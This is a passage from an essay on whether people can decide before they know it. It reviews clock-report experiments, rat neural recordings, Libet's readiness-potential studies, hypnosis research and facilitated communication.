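The choices of four participants closely followed the predictions. To see how easily this could happen by chance, Kang and colleagues shuffled each person's clock settings among the motion strengths 400 times and made new predictions from the shuffled data. For each of the four, hardly any of the shuffled versions predicted the choices as well as the real data. The researchers also tried predicting the four people's choices from one another's clock settings, and none of the 531,441 combinations they tested did better than using each person's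 own.

The clock settings predict how often a participant chooses "right" at each motion strength, though they would not show what she chose in a particular trial. It is still surprising that they predict this much, since participants were only trying to say when they had decided.

### Could they have worked out the times afterwards?

Perhaps the participants never noticed themselves deciding. When asked for a time, they might have reasoned that the dots had been hard to read, so the decision must have taken a while. Such self-interpretation would also produce later clock settings for weaker motion.

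Kang and colleagues tested this idea with artificial clock settings. They drew a range of curves on which the reported time got later as the motion got weaker, fitted each one as closely as possible to the real reports, and used it to predict the choices. The predictions were poor unless the curve nearly matched the real reports. A participant who was guessing the time from the difficulty of the trial would have needed luck to produce the right curve.

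The trials in which the dots appeared for only 0.2 seconds are evidence against another explanation, that she used the clock to express confidence and set it early when she was sure. People generally judged the direction less well in these trials, so they should have been less confident and set the clock later, but they set it earlier.

Another check used the random motion of the dots. Most dots jump at random, so any display happens to look more rightward at some moments and more leftward at others. The researchers measured this chance motion in the first and second halves of the 0.8-second displays. They also subtracted the delay d from each clock report to estimate when the person had stopped adding evidence. When the estimate fell near the middle of the display, chance motion in the first half influenced the choice more than that in the second half. In the remaining trials, they found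 no such difference. The clock reports therefore helped to separate the evidence people had used from the evidence they had ignored. The analysis pooled four people's trials and compared only two halves of a display, so it cannot show how precise any single report was.

These checks make it unlikely that the four participants were guessing from difficulty or confidence, but they do not rule out every kind of self-interpretation. Carruthers could say that reaching the threshold sets off something sensory, such as the word "right" in inner speech, and that the person quickly takes this as a sign that she has decided. If this interpretation always took about the same time, it would be included in d. The experiment supports the claim that people's reports depend on the decision being complete, but it does not show how people learn that it is.

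The delay also makes it hard to say exactly when people became aware of their decisions. Kang and colleagues suggest that a decision enters awareness because the evidence has reached a threshold, though they allow that awareness might lag a little behind. But d varied from 0.13 to 0.79 seconds among the four participants. Recordings from monkeys suggest that the dots take about 0.2 seconds to start affecting the running total. If the same is true of people, the first participant placed decisions slightly too early, and the third placed them more than half a second too late. Some of this discrepancy may be real lag in awareness, and some may be error in reading the clock, since clock reports have well-known biases, which Han, Steinborn and Cao (2026) review in *Decoding time from space*. The settings are better evidence of the order of two decisions than of the exact time of either.

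### The fifth participant

The fifth participant's clock settings did not predict his choices. The time formula fitted the settings badly, and the best fit required a delay of 1.46 seconds, longer than the dots were ever on the screen. But his choices depended on the motion in the usual way.

In a second experiment, the same five people answered as soon as they were ready and then set the clock. Everyone's choices and reaction times fitted the model, including the fifth participant's, so he seems to have accumulated evidence and committed to a choice normally. But he reported deciding before he moved his hand in only 15 per cent of trials, compared with 52 to 98 per cent for the others.

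He failed to identify *when* he decided, but he may have known perfectly well *that* he had, since in the first experiment he never pressed the button for not having decided. He might have misunderstood the clock, misremembered the position of the hand or had no clear sense of the moment. Whatever the cause, his case shows that someone can complete decisions in an orderly way without being able to date them. It also makes the other four results more convincing, because it shows that doing the task does not automatically produce clock settings that predict choices.

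The fourth participant did use the button, in 5 per cent of trials. The model allows for this, since the total may not reach either threshold before the dots disappear. The participant still had to choose a side after the beep and may have picked whichever was ahead. If so, the participant correctly reported not having decided beforehand.

### Dating a commitment without asking

Luo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Transitions in dynamical regime and neural mode during perceptual decisions*, looked for the moment of commitment in the brains of 12 rats. Each rat held its nose in a central port while loudspeakers on its left and right played clicks at random times. The combined rate was about 40 clicks a second, divided 39 to 1 in the easiest trials and 26 to 14 in the hardest. The clicks continued for 0.2 to 1 second. The rat could then turn to either side, and it received water if it chose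 the side that had played more clicks.

Fine probes recorded hundreds of neurons at once in the frontal cortex and the striatum, a deeper structure involved in choosing actions. The researchers first used a machine-learning method to describe how the activity changed over time, without specifying when a decision should end. They found an early phase in a trial, when the clicks largely drove the activity, and a later phase, when the activity hardly responded to clicks and developed in a different direction under its own dynamics. According to the Simons Foundation's *Scientists Pinpoint the Moment of Decision in the Rat Brain*, the loss of sensitivity to clicks puzzled the team at first, but they then realized this was to be expected once an animal has made up its mind.

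Luo and colleagues adapted the evidence-accumulation model to find when the change happened in individual trials. They let each neuron's firing depend on the running total differently before and after the threshold. One neuron might follow the total closely while the clicks are adding up and then stop, while its neighbour starts to respond only after the threshold. A single neuron's firing is too noisy to reveal the moment of change, but the researchers could detect it from many neurons changing together. They dated the commitment to the point where the model gave a probability above 80 per cent that the total had reached a threshold.

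They found such a point in about 35 per cent of trials. Its timing varied relative to both the start of the clicks and the rat's movement, and it could come a second or more before the movement. An observer could not have identified it by watching the rat or listening to the clicks.

If the estimated time marks commitment, earlier clicks should affect the rat's choice and later ones should not. Luo and colleagues tested this on 9,397 trials with enough clicks before and after the estimated moment. They lined the trials up by that moment and calculated how much the clicks at each point in time had influenced the choice. Clicks before the moment influenced the choice, but their influence dropped abruptly to zero afterward. When they lined the trials up by the start of the clicks instead, the drop disappeared, because the rats had committed at different times in different trials and averaging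 smoothed it out.

The test measured which way real rats turned, so the result did not simply follow from the model's assumption that later clicks have no effect. If the rats had still been weighing the clicks after the estimated moment, those clicks should have kept influencing their choices. Two other findings also fit what would be expected of commitment times. The researchers found a commitment time more often when one side had a clear majority of clicks, and the rats made more mistakes in trials where the researchers could not find one.

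A subtler worry is that Luo and colleagues used the rat's eventual choice, as well as the clicks and the neural activity, to estimate the time of commitment in each trial. Bondy, Charlton and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide coordination of internal signals during decision-making*, used only the clicks and the neural activity. They recorded thousands of neurons at once in three more rats, with eight probes in each brain. Using neurons in the primary motor cortex and requiring a probability of 95 per cent, they could date a commitment in 48 per cent of trials, and the clicks again abruptly stopped affecting the choice after it. Estimates from other regions did not consistently show this cut-off, so the method depends on which region is recorded.

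Bondy and colleagues also found that the decision process was spread across much of the brain. Before the rat committed to a choice, the activity that predicted its choice rose and fell together across these regions, as if they all reflected a single running total. At commitment, the whole pattern changed. This fits the proposal by Thura and colleagues that choosing an action and carrying it out are two modes of one system.

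The neuroscientist Matteo Carandini, who was not involved in the work, raised two concerns in The Transmitter's *Widely distributed brain areas sync to orchestrate decisions in rodents*. The follow-up study used only three rats, and the animals may have made small, unnoticed movements, such as a flick of the tail. Such movements could make it hard to tell which brain signals belong to the decision, but they would not explain why the rats stopped using the clicks.

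The method does not require a rat to report anything, so it could in principle date a commitment in an animal that cannot speak or a person who is wrong about her own decision. For the same reason, it does not measure awareness. A rat might feel the moment of decision as it happens, half a second later or never, and in each case the clicks would stop affecting its choice at the same point. Luo and colleagues' evidence that the animal "makes up its mind" is that it has stopped responding to the clicks.

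Commitment in this sense need not be permanent. Carlos Brody, who led the research, told the Simons Foundation that changing one's mind takes more than collecting new evidence, because the brain also has to return to the state in which it was open to evidence. That return would be a physical counterpart of reopening a question. The team had not yet studied how it happens.

### From dots and clicks to other decisions

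Together, the two experiments suggest that a commitment can happen before any outward sign, that researchers can date it, and that people can often notice it in themselves. But neither experiment showed all three in the same subject. Luo and colleagues dated commitments in animals, which could not report whether they noticed them. Kang and colleagues asked people about their decisions but had no brain recordings to date each decision independently of those reports.

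A researcher would need both measures in one person to find an unnoticed decision of the kind that philosophers argue about. Kang and colleagues' participants were also unlikely to make many such decisions, because they knew before every trial that they would have to report the moment of decision, and their training and testing together took an average of 55 days. Their success in noticing decisions they were looking for is only limited evidence of what people notice when nobody has told them to look.

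Five people and a small number of rats are also a narrow basis for conclusions about decisions in general. The many trials make the findings about each individual fairly secure, but they don't show how common people like the fifth participant are. Brody says it is unknown whether human brains work like those of rats. Carandini would be surprised if they did not, at least for simple choices about which side a stimulus is on. Another neuroscientist, Daeyeol Lee, warns that we cannot learn everything about complex human decisions from rodents.

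The tasks are also simple in that each choice depended on a question of fact. People watching the dots judged which way the dots were moving, and the instructions then determined their answer. The rats chose where to turn, but the correct turn depended only on a count of clicks. Because these tasks have correct answers and the experimenters control the evidence, the researchers could check exactly what had affected each choice, which isn't possible for most decisions about what to do.

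*Temporal experience modifies future thoughts* (2020) used the clock for less perceptual decisions. Participants listened to statements, decided whether they agreed, and noted where a dot was on the clock when they felt they had decided. But they were also told to note the earliest moment they had an inkling of their decision, and an inkling may be only a leaning. Agreeing with a statement also has no accuracy rate that researchers could use to check the reported time. The same problem would arise with Nora, whose evidence about flats came in over two months, partly from her own memory and imagination. She might also have changed how much she cared about light or rent during that time, whereas the rats' reward always depended on the same thing.

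## Does the brain commit to a movement before the person knows it?

People judging moving dots get their evidence from the dots. Benjamin Libet instead studied decisions that nothing outside the person prompts, such as when to flex a wrist for no particular reason. His results are the best-known evidence that people decide before they know it. If the results do show this, everyone is briefly in Nora's position before each spontaneous movement.

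### Libet's experiment

In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act in Relation to Onset of Cerebral Activity*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked students to watch the kind of clock that Kang and colleagues later adopted. The students waited for one full turn, about two and a half seconds, and then flexed the fingers or wrist of their right hand whenever they felt like it. In most sessions, the researchers told them to let the urge "appear on its own at any time without any preplanning". After each movement, the students used the clock to report when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, and a sensor on the forearm detected when the muscle became active.

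The readiness potential is too faint to pick out in a single trial, so the researchers lined up 40 trials by the moment of muscle activity and averaged them. They repeated this over many sessions with five students and obtained these average times:

| Event | Time before muscle activity |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential begins, in series with some planning ahead | 1,025 ms |
| Readiness potential begins, in most series without planning | 535 ms |
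| Student reports wanting to move | 204 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | 86 ms |

In most series without planning, the readiness potential began about 350 milliseconds before the time participants gave for wanting to move. In five other series it began much later, 270 milliseconds before the movement.

Libet and his team concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act unconsciously. The argument runs as follows:

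1. The readiness potential begins when the brain starts to bring about the movement.
2. The readiness potential begins before the person is aware of wanting to move.
3. Therefore, the brain starts to bring about the movement before the person is aware of wanting to move.

The brain can start to bring about a movement before the person is committed to making it. Libet himself thought that people still had time to veto a movement after they became aware of wanting to make it. For the argument to show that people *decide* before they know it, premise 1 would have to be that the readiness potential begins when the person commits to moving.

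Premise 2 has held up fairly well. *What is the intention to move and when does it occur?* (Triggiani, Kreiman and colleagues, 2023) summarises a meta-analysis by Braun and colleagues, in which the readiness potential began on average 479 milliseconds before the reported intention. Only six published studies contributed to that figure.

Much earlier, Libet's students had also consciously decided to move, and as *The performance of mind* (2026) points out, only the exact timing remained open. The experiment is therefore about the decision to move *now*, which is a small part of what people usually decide.

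Three of the students said that a few of their movements had surprised them, because they had felt no urge beforehand. This does not show that they decided to move without knowing it, because they may have forgotten a brief urge, or moved without deciding to, as the man in Mele's example does when he unlocks his office door every morning.

### Predicting a choice seconds ahead

Libet's students made the same movement every time, so he could not test whether their brain activity predicted which of several options they would choose. In 2008, Chun Siong Soon and colleagues let people choose whether to move their left or right hand. The participants lay in an fMRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity, and watched letters that changed every half-second. After moving, they said which letter had been on the screen when they made their choice. On average, they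 reported choosing about one second before they moved.

According to Triggiani and colleagues, activity at the very front of the brain and in the parietal cortex predicted the choice of hand slightly better than chance seven seconds beforehand. Blood flow responds slowly to brain activity, so Soon's team estimated that the activity itself came up to ten seconds before the choice.

Guessing would be right half the time. According to the summary of Soon's results in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* (Mitelut, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), the predictions were a few percentage points better than that several seconds before the movement. Even at the time of the movement, they were right only about 60 per cent of the time.

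Mele replies that such activity may reflect a slight bias towards one hand rather than a decision. For example, someone who has pressed with her right hand three times in a row may feel a mild pull towards the left. A predictor that detected this pull would do better than chance, even though she had not yet decided which hand to use and might well use her right again.

He makes a similar point about Libet's experiment. The early readiness potential may accompany an urge to move, or something that will later cause an urge, and a person can have an urge without intending to act on it. Libet's team did not separate urges from intentions. They asked the students about "wanting" to move, but also described the experience to them as an urge, an intention or a decision.

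Mele also argues that the readiness potential begins too early to mark the decision to flex. If people decided at that point, their decisions would take about 550 milliseconds to move a muscle. But people who have agreed to flex at a signal do so within roughly 230 milliseconds, including the time they take to detect the signal. This suggests that the intention to flex right away comes much closer to the movement, although responding to a signal may work differently from choosing one's own moment.

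### How chance can produce an early rise

In 2012, Aaron Schurger and colleagues proposed an explanation of the readiness potential in which no particular event marks its start. They adapted the evidence-accumulation model to a task with no evidence. In their model, the instruction to move at some point provides a weak, constant push toward movement, and random fluctuations in brain activity raise or lower the running total. The person moves when the total reaches a threshold.

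Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, used this model with the 2012 values. In each small step of time, the activity x changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cε√Δt

The symbols have the following meanings:

- I is the constant push, set at 0.11.
- k is the leak, set at 0.5. It pulls x back down, more strongly the higher x is.
- c is the strength of the random fluctuations, set at 0.1.
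- ε is a random number, drawn afresh at each step from a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1.
- Δt is the length of a step, set at 0.001 seconds.

The threshold is 0.298. Without the random term, x would rise to 0.11 / 0.5 = 0.22, where the push and the leak balance, and stay there, so the person would never move. With the random term, x fluctuates around 0.22, typically by c / √(2k) = 0.1. The threshold is only 0.078 above 0.22, so x will reach it before long, but chance determines when.

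Suppose we record many runs, line them up by the moment each one crossed the threshold of 0.298, and average x across runs at each earlier time. A few milliseconds before the crossing, every run must have been close to 0.298, since x changes in small steps. Half a second before the crossing, many runs were still fairly high, because the leak takes about two seconds to remove most of a fluctuation, but others were lower. The further back we look, the less the average reflects the coming crossing.

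The averaged curve climbs smoothly towards the movement, but a single run may have fallen several times on the way. Other runs may have climbed to the same level below the threshold, then dropped back without producing a movement at that time. On this model, the person commits when x reaches the threshold, shortly before moving, and the point where the averaged curve starts to rise does not correspond to any event.

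The model shows that an early rise in activity does not have to be an early decision. It does not prove that random fluctuations cause the readiness potential, because other models, including one in which activity rises in a straight line, produce a similar curve. *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome* (Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues, 2025) links the signal to the effects people expect their movement to have.

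### Stopping in time

In 2016, Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues tested whether people can still cancel a movement after the readiness potential begins. Participants pressed a pedal whenever they liked while a computer monitored their brain activity and tried to show them a stop signal when it detected that they were about to move. They could usually cancel the movement if the signal came more than about 200 milliseconds before it would have begun. This suggests that people are not yet committed to moving when the readiness potential begins.

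The early readiness potential therefore does not make a movement inevitable. People may still be able to cancel the movement even during part of the last 200 milliseconds, because seeing a stop signal and reacting to it takes up some of that time.

But a person who can cancel a movement may still have decided to make it. A woman who has decided to cross the road can still stop when somebody shouts, because the shout gives her a reason to reconsider. The clicks in Luo and colleagues' rat experiment were a better test of commitment, because they were evidence about the choice the rat was making, and the rat stopped using them. Nobody has an equally good test for a movement that a person makes for no particular reason, since there is no evidence for her to ignore.

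### Trials that end without a movement

Averaging backwards from movements leaves out all the times when brain activity rises and no movement follows. *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (Jeay-Bizot et al., 2026) compares this to studying only people who have just started a diet, who will, on average, have been gaining weight beforehand. But many people gain weight without dieting, and those who do diet didn't decide to do so when they gained the first pound.

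The researchers therefore collected matching trials without a movement. Fifteen people watched a slideshow of nature photographs, and a word before each picture indicated whether the trial was "manual" or "automatic". In manual trials, they looked at the picture for at least about three seconds and pressed a button when they wanted the next one. In automatic trials, the picture changed by itself after a delay that the computer drew from that person's viewing times. Both kinds of trial involved a similar wait and expectation of a new picture, but only the manual ones ended in a movement. Each person completed between 350 and 1,400 trials.

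When the researchers averaged the manual trials in the usual way, they found a familiar slow rise that began between 0.53 and 1.13 seconds before the press, depending on how they defined its start. They then trained a program to tell manual trials from automatic ones, using half a second of brain activity at a time. Its score was the probability that it would rank a random manual trial above a random automatic one, so guessing would score 0.5 and perfect performance would score 1.

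The score stayed close to 0.5 until about 0.1 seconds before the press, then climbed steeply and reached 0.87 just after it. By less strict definitions, the climb began as early as 0.44 seconds before the press, partly because of a few unusual participants. For the median participant, the score did not become reliably better than guessing until 0.02 seconds after the press.

The same program appeared to predict movements one to two seconds earlier when the researchers dropped the automatic trials and, like several earlier teams, compared activity just before a press with activity from nearly three seconds before it. But they got the same early success with artificial noise that contained no sign of movement. In a signal that changes slowly, two moments tend to differ more the further apart they are, whether or not a movement is about to happen.

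The journal eLife published the reviewers' objections with the paper. One review questioned the study's statistical power, meaning its chance of detecting a real effect. The program's score was slightly above 0.5 before the last 0.1 seconds, and with 15 participants a weak early signal could easily fall short of statistical significance. The program's success at the moment of the press does not show that it could have detected such a signal.

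This is a fair objection to the claim that early activity contains no information about a coming movement. It gives less support to the idea of an early commitment, because one would expect a weak signal from a bias, whereas a commitment should usually lead to a movement. The researchers accept, however, that the activity of individual neurons might reflect an early commitment that scalp recordings can't detect.

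The same review raised a problem with the half-second windows. The score for 0.1 seconds before the press uses activity from 0.6 to 0.1 seconds before it, so some of the useful information could have come from the early part. But if that part alone had been enough, the program should also have succeeded with windows that ended earlier. It may have needed both early and late activity. Shorter windows would help settle this.

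The other review pointed out that the two kinds of trial differed in whether people moved, so the results concern movement and not intention. If a person first decides to press and her brain then prepares the finger, a program that detects the preparation will date the decision too late. She also knew from the start, from the word "manual", that she would be pressing the button, so at most the experiment dates her commitment to press it at that moment.

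### Interrupting people before they move

Another approach is to interrupt people and ask what they were about to do. In the experiment by Gavenas and colleagues, 24 students waited for about three seconds and then pressed a key whenever they liked. In some trials a tone sounded before they pressed, and they had to hold back and say whether they had been preparing to move when they heard it. The researchers analysed the brain recordings of the 20 students who had a visible readiness potential.

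After about a quarter of the tones, the students pressed the key anyway within 0.2 seconds, presumably because it was too late to stop. A clear readiness potential came before these presses. When the students stopped, the signal was much the same whether they then said yes or no. The researchers calculated that the data were about eleven times more probable if there was no difference than if there was one.

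Some earlier experiments had found a readiness potential before people said they were preparing to move. Gavenas's team could reproduce that result by counting failures to stop as "yes" answers. Earlier researchers may therefore have mixed people who knew they were preparing with people who were already about to move.

In computer simulations, the version of Schurger's model that best matched the students' answers had people answer according to whether their brain activity rose or fell in the 0.2 seconds *after* the tone. If this is right, people check whether they are preparing to move when they are asked, so a "yes" does not show that they were aware of it beforehand. But the recordings did not show the difference after the tone that this version predicts, perhaps because the brain's response to the sound hid it. The answers may also have depended on a rhythm over the motor cortex, which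 was slightly weaker before "yes" answers, although one of the two statistical tests left this uncertain.

Huang, Seghezzi and Haggard (2026), in *Action fluency and conscious intention*, got a different result with a more natural task. They gave 51 people categories such as animals and asked them to type as many examples as they could in a minute. A tone sometimes interrupted the participants between words, and they said whether they had been about to type another word and, if so, which one. "Yes" became the more likely answer a little over a second before the estimated start of typing. In the 26 people whose brain activity the researchers analysed, a signal resembling the readiness potential was stronger before "yes" answers.

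This suggests that people can know what they are about to do well before they do it, at least when somebody asks. The exact timing is much less certain. The tone prevented the action, so the researchers had to estimate when it would have happened from the person's usual pace, and a correction for bias moved their estimates from just over one second to about 1.8 seconds. Unlike key-pressing, the task also requires finding a word. Someone who has just thought of "newt" will say that she was about to type it, and the brain signal may reflect finding the word as much as preparing to move.

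Huang's team use Matsuhashi and Hallett's proposal that an intention passes two thresholds. A person can report the intention if asked once it passes the lower threshold, and notices it unprompted once it passes the higher one. If they are right, Nora might be able to report a decision when her sister asks, even if she would not have noticed it by herself. But if Gavenas's team are right about how people answer, the question might also produce some of what Nora reports.

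### Recordings from inside the brain

Electrodes on the scalp pick up the combined activity of huge numbers of neurons. For *Neuronal responses in the human primary motor cortex*, Noel, Bockbrader and colleagues (2025) instead recorded from electrodes inside the motor cortex of one paralysed man. When a program detected from this activity that he was trying to close his hand, it stimulated his forearm muscles to close it. The researchers could switch off the stimulation, so that his hand did not move when he intended it to, or close his hand when he had not intended it. He used a Libet clock to report when he had intended to move.

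When he intended a movement but his hand stayed still, the average firing of the neurons began to rise 14 milliseconds after he reported forming the intention, give or take about 120 milliseconds. In earlier recordings from other patients, neurons further forward in the brain changed their firing 700 to 1,500 milliseconds before the reported intention. People might therefore become aware of an intention when activity reaches the motor cortex.

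However, other measures of the same brain area gave an earlier time. The program's output began to differ between intended and unintended movements 1.1 seconds before the hand closed, while the man typically reported intending to move about 0.6 seconds before it closed. He also reported his hand movements as happening nearly half a second earlier than they did. If his reports of intending were too early by the same amount, the neurons fired about half a second before he was aware of intending. Noel's team warn that his injury and his years of practice with the device may have changed his sense of time.

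The predictions made furthest ahead of a movement come from animals. Mitelut and colleagues trained six thirsty mice to pull a lever for water and filmed activity across the surface of their brains. A program could distinguish the activity before a pull from activity at other times, typically three to five seconds ahead. When the researchers used only pulls that came at least 15 seconds after the previous one, the average lead time fell to between 1.6 and 3.1 seconds, depending on the mouse. Smoothing the signals lengthened it again.

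The mice earned water only if they had left the lever alone for three seconds, so some of this activity may reflect waiting for the right moment. A waiting mouse may already plan to pull the lever, and a signal of that plan would predict the pull without showing when the mouse committed to pulling right then. Mice also can't report whether they know they have committed to a movement.

When a mouse moved its paw for no apparent reason, average activity in the motor cortex began to rise one to two seconds beforehand. Yet the program could not predict these movements better than chance. This may be because the researchers had recorded only a few hundred of them, spread over months. But the failure also fits the slideshow results, where an average rise did not help to predict individual movements.

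### How far to trust the reported times

Libet's own results show some of the errors in people's reports. His students reported moving 86 milliseconds before their muscles became active, and they judged that a faint pulse on the hand came 47 milliseconds earlier than it did, on average. Libet and colleagues used the error for the pulse to correct the reported time of wanting to move, which changed its average from about 200 to about 150 milliseconds before the movement. This correction assumes that people misjudge the timing of a pulse on the skin and an urge by the same amount. The reports also depended on the order of the tasks. Students who had just spent a session timing their movements reported wanting to move 240 milliseconds before the movement, compared with 191 milliseconds for those who timed their wanting first.

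Events after a movement can change when people say they intended it. In an experiment by Banks and Isham, which Triggiani and colleagues describe, people pressed a button without feeling it click. They heard a beep between 5 and 60 milliseconds later and took it to mark the press. The later the beep came, the later they said they had intended to press. Lau and colleagues stimulated people's brains with a magnetic pulse 200 milliseconds after a movement had begun, and the time at which people said they had intended the movement shifted 16 milliseconds earlier.

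The beep came after the press, so it could not have changed when the intention occurred. People must have inferred the time of their intention at least partly from when they thought they had moved. This is self-interpretation, though it may add to some direct awareness of the intention rather than replace it.

The reported time of an intention also varies from person to person. Lush and colleagues found that people who were hard to hypnotise placed their intention about 100 milliseconds before the movement, while highly hypnotisable people placed it about 20 milliseconds *after*. The clock cannot show whether the second group becomes aware of its intentions later or is worse at timing them.

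Most of these shifts are far smaller than the gap of several hundred milliseconds between the start of the readiness potential and the reported wanting, so they do not overturn Libet's order of events. But if people commit only in the last 100 or 200 milliseconds before moving, the errors are as large as the interval that researchers need to measure. It is then also in doubt whether commitment or awareness comes first, because the average reported intention in Braun's meta-analysis came 122 milliseconds before the movement, almost the same time as Jeay-Bizot's program began to succeed.

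### Deciding before knowing

These experiments show that brain activity that makes a movement somewhat more likely can begin before people report wanting to move. They do not show that people commit to the movement before they know it. The person may make the decision later and be aware of making it, or the brain may complete the decision in the last fifth of a second before the movement and the person may notice a moment afterwards. The clock is too inaccurate to distinguish between these possibilities.

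Even if awareness does lag by a tenth of a second, people could still be aware of their decisions, because awareness of deciding, in the sense used here, includes knowledge that comes soon afterwards. A short delay would be evidence against the idea that awareness starts the movement, but we should expect one if noticing takes time.

It is also unclear how much wrist-flexing reveals about decisions that people make for reasons. In 2019, Uri Maoz and colleagues had people choose between pairs of charities. In some trials the choice affected which charity would receive a $1,000 donation, while in others both would receive the same amount either way. They found the usual readiness potential before the choices that made no difference, but not before those that did.

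This fits Schurger's model, since random fluctuations are more likely to settle a choice when nothing else does. But it does not show that people are aware of their important decisions as they make them. A decision about a donation might begin unconsciously without showing up as a readiness potential, and a person might still make it without noticing.

Nora's case differs from Libet's in the importance of the decision and the length of the delay. She went from Thursday to Sunday without knowing she had decided, whereas the disputed delay in his experiment is less than a second.

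## Choosing without the feeling of choosing, and the feeling without the choice

The students in Libet's experiments nearly always felt that they had wanted to move, and the dispute was about when that feeling came. But people can act for a purpose and sincerely deny that they are doing it. They can also feel that they have made a choice when someone else made it, or before they have made it. Such cases suggest that deciding and the feeling of having decided come from different processes.

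### Acting under hypnosis

A hypnotist tells a woman that her arm is growing lighter and floating upwards. Her arm rises, and she says it went up by itself. She could easily have raised it on purpose, so hypnosis seems to have changed how the movement feels to her rather than what she can do.

Dienes and Perner, in *Executive control without conscious awareness* (2007), propose that she does intend to raise her arm but is not aware of intending it. They start from the philosopher David Rosenthal's theory that a mental state is conscious only if the person has a further thought about being in it, which he calls a higher-order thought, or HOT. On their account, an intention is a kind of instruction, such as "Raise the arm!", that can start and guide the movement without a HOT. It becomes conscious only when the woman also thinks "I am intending to raise my arm". Under hypnosis she forms the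 instruction but not the accurate thought about it. Dienes and Perner call this *cold control*, because it is control without a HOT.

The same idea can explain hallucinations. *Strategies that reduce Stroop interference* gives the example of a person who intends to imagine a buzzing mosquito. If she is unaware of that intention, she may seem to hear a real mosquito.

Dienes and Perner think that expectations probably suppress the thought about intending. Expectations alone don't usually make people see or miss things. In an experiment they cite, people who felt certain that a sheet of paper would be blank still saw the "8" on it. But a woman who expects her arm to rise by itself has a reason not to believe that she is raising it.

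The main evidence for a hidden intention comes from hypnotic suggestions that habit could not carry out. After a suggestion to forget the number 4, some people count their fingers "1, 2, 3, 5, 6" and cannot explain why they have one too many. To skip the 4, they must override a very strong habit at exactly the right moment. In a 1979 experiment, a highly hypnotisable person who had been told to be blind did worse than chance at naming the emotions in photographs of faces. Someone who could not see the faces would have been guessing and scored at about chance. To do reliably worse, this person must have recognised the emotions and avoided the right answers.

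Researchers of different schools agree that such people's experience really does change and that they are not simply pretending, according to the review *Time perception and the experience of agency in meditation and hypnosis*. In *Hypnotic suggestion versus sensory modulation of bodily awareness*, participants' responses had no detectable connection with how much they wanted to make a good impression, though the researchers could not rule out every effect of what participants thought was expected of them.

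Even if the experience is genuine, there may be no hidden intention. According to dissociated control theory, which Woody and Bowers proposed in 1994, the suggestion triggers the action directly because the person's system for intentional control is weakened. Dienes and Semmens-Wheeler (2012) describe a case in which this theory and cold control theory lead to different predictions. Suppose that someone's frontal lobes are impaired, so that she sometimes fails to perform an action she intends. If cold control theory is right, she should fail just as often under hypnosis, because she needs the same intention, but if dissociated control theory is right, she could succeed.

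Palfi, Parris and colleagues explain in *Can unconscious intentions be more effective than conscious intentions?* that, under cold control theory, a hypnotic response differs from an ordinary one only in whether the person is aware of the intention. Hypnosis should therefore not give anyone new abilities. People are normally slow to name the ink colour of the word "red" when it appears in blue, because they can't help reading the word. In 2002, Raz and colleagues greatly reduced or eliminated this delay in highly hypnotisable people by suggesting that they could not read the words. Cold control theory implies that the same people could reduce the delay just as much by trying, without any suggestion. If they could not, an ordinary intention would not fully explain the hypnotic response.

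A third theory, response set theory, holds that all behaviour is unintentional and that the feeling of agency is an illusion that comes afterwards. On this view, the woman never had an intention that she could lose track of, and people who raise an arm in the ordinary way don't have one either.

Lush and colleagues found that highly hypnotisable people report their intentions unusually late on Libet's clock. This fits cold control theory, because such people may be slower to form thoughts about what they intend. If the theory is correct, the woman is aware of her movement but not of the intention behind it. This does not show that she made a *decision* without knowing it, because she knowingly decided to cooperate with the hypnotist and may then have formed the intention without a further decision, like the man who unlocks his office every morning.

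### Writing someone else's answers

In facilitated communication, a helper steadies the hand of a person who cannot speak, and that person appears to type. The teacher Rosemary Crossley devised the technique for people with autism, cerebral palsy and other conditions, and some clients who had never said a word seemed to produce long, fluent reports. Researchers then played different questions to helper and client through headphones, and the typed answers matched the questions the helpers had heard. Saloviita, Leppänen and Ojalammi note that successive reviews found no support for the claim that the words came from the clients, though hundreds of helpers had sincerely believed it.

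In *Clever Hands* (2003), Wegner, Fuller and Sparrow asked two separate questions: why helpers give sensible answers when they are trying not to contribute, and why they credit those answers to someone else.

To study the first part, they asked 64 students to answer yes-or-no questions at random. The students still got 82 per cent of the easy ones right, such as whether a triangle has three sides, compared with 54 per cent of the hard ones, such as whether Alfred Hitchcock ate meat. In another experiment, a $50 prize for the most random answers did not make people less accurate, but it did affect how accurate they thought they were. Those competing for the prize thought they had got 52 per cent right, when they had got 64 per cent.

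In the second part, 19 students each rested two fingers on keys marked "yes" and "no". A partner, secretly working for the researchers, placed two fingers on top. The students heard questions and had to sense which key the partner wanted to press, then press it for her. They believed she heard the questions too, but she heard none. The students still answered 87 per cent of the easy questions correctly. When the researchers asked who had influenced the answers, the students gave the partner 36 per cent of the credit on average, and six gave her more than half.

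In a further experiment with 66 students, some watched a film that presented facilitated communication as a success, while others watched one that debunked it. The first group gave the partner 41 per cent of the credit and the second group 24 per cent. The first group was also more likely to say they had felt a pulse in the partner's finger. But the film made no difference to how many questions students got right, and their accuracy was almost unrelated to how much credit they gave the partner, with a correlation of −0.01.

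Wegner and colleagues conclude that one process produces the answer and another determines whom the person credits with it. The film is good evidence for this, because it changed whom people credited without changing the answers. The correlation is weaker evidence, because the students gave one rating for all the questions, while the accuracy score covered only the easy factual ones. Many of the questions were about the partner's own life, such as whether she was a vegetarian, and a student might have credited her partner mainly with those answers.

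The students knew that they were pressing keys and choosing which one to press. They were wrong only about where their answers came from, so their mistake was closer to not knowing why they chose than to being unaware of choosing at all.

Helpers outside the laboratory did much more than press "yes" or "no". One researcher who watched them work found a surprising amount of open help. They typed the first letters of a word to get the client started, or finished a phrase once they thought they knew what the client meant. *Can facilitators NOT cue their clients, even if they wanted to?* points out that small involuntary movements cannot account for long messages.

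The distinction between deciding *that* and deciding *to* may explain how a helper could write whole sentences without feeling like their author. She might ask herself what the client is trying to say and conclude that the next word is "home". To her, this is a judgement about an existing message. But if there is no such message, her conclusion determines what appears on the screen, and she has made a choice without realising it. Of these cases, this comes closest to an unnoticed decision, though it depends on a guess about what helpers were thinking.

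### When a thought feels like a cause

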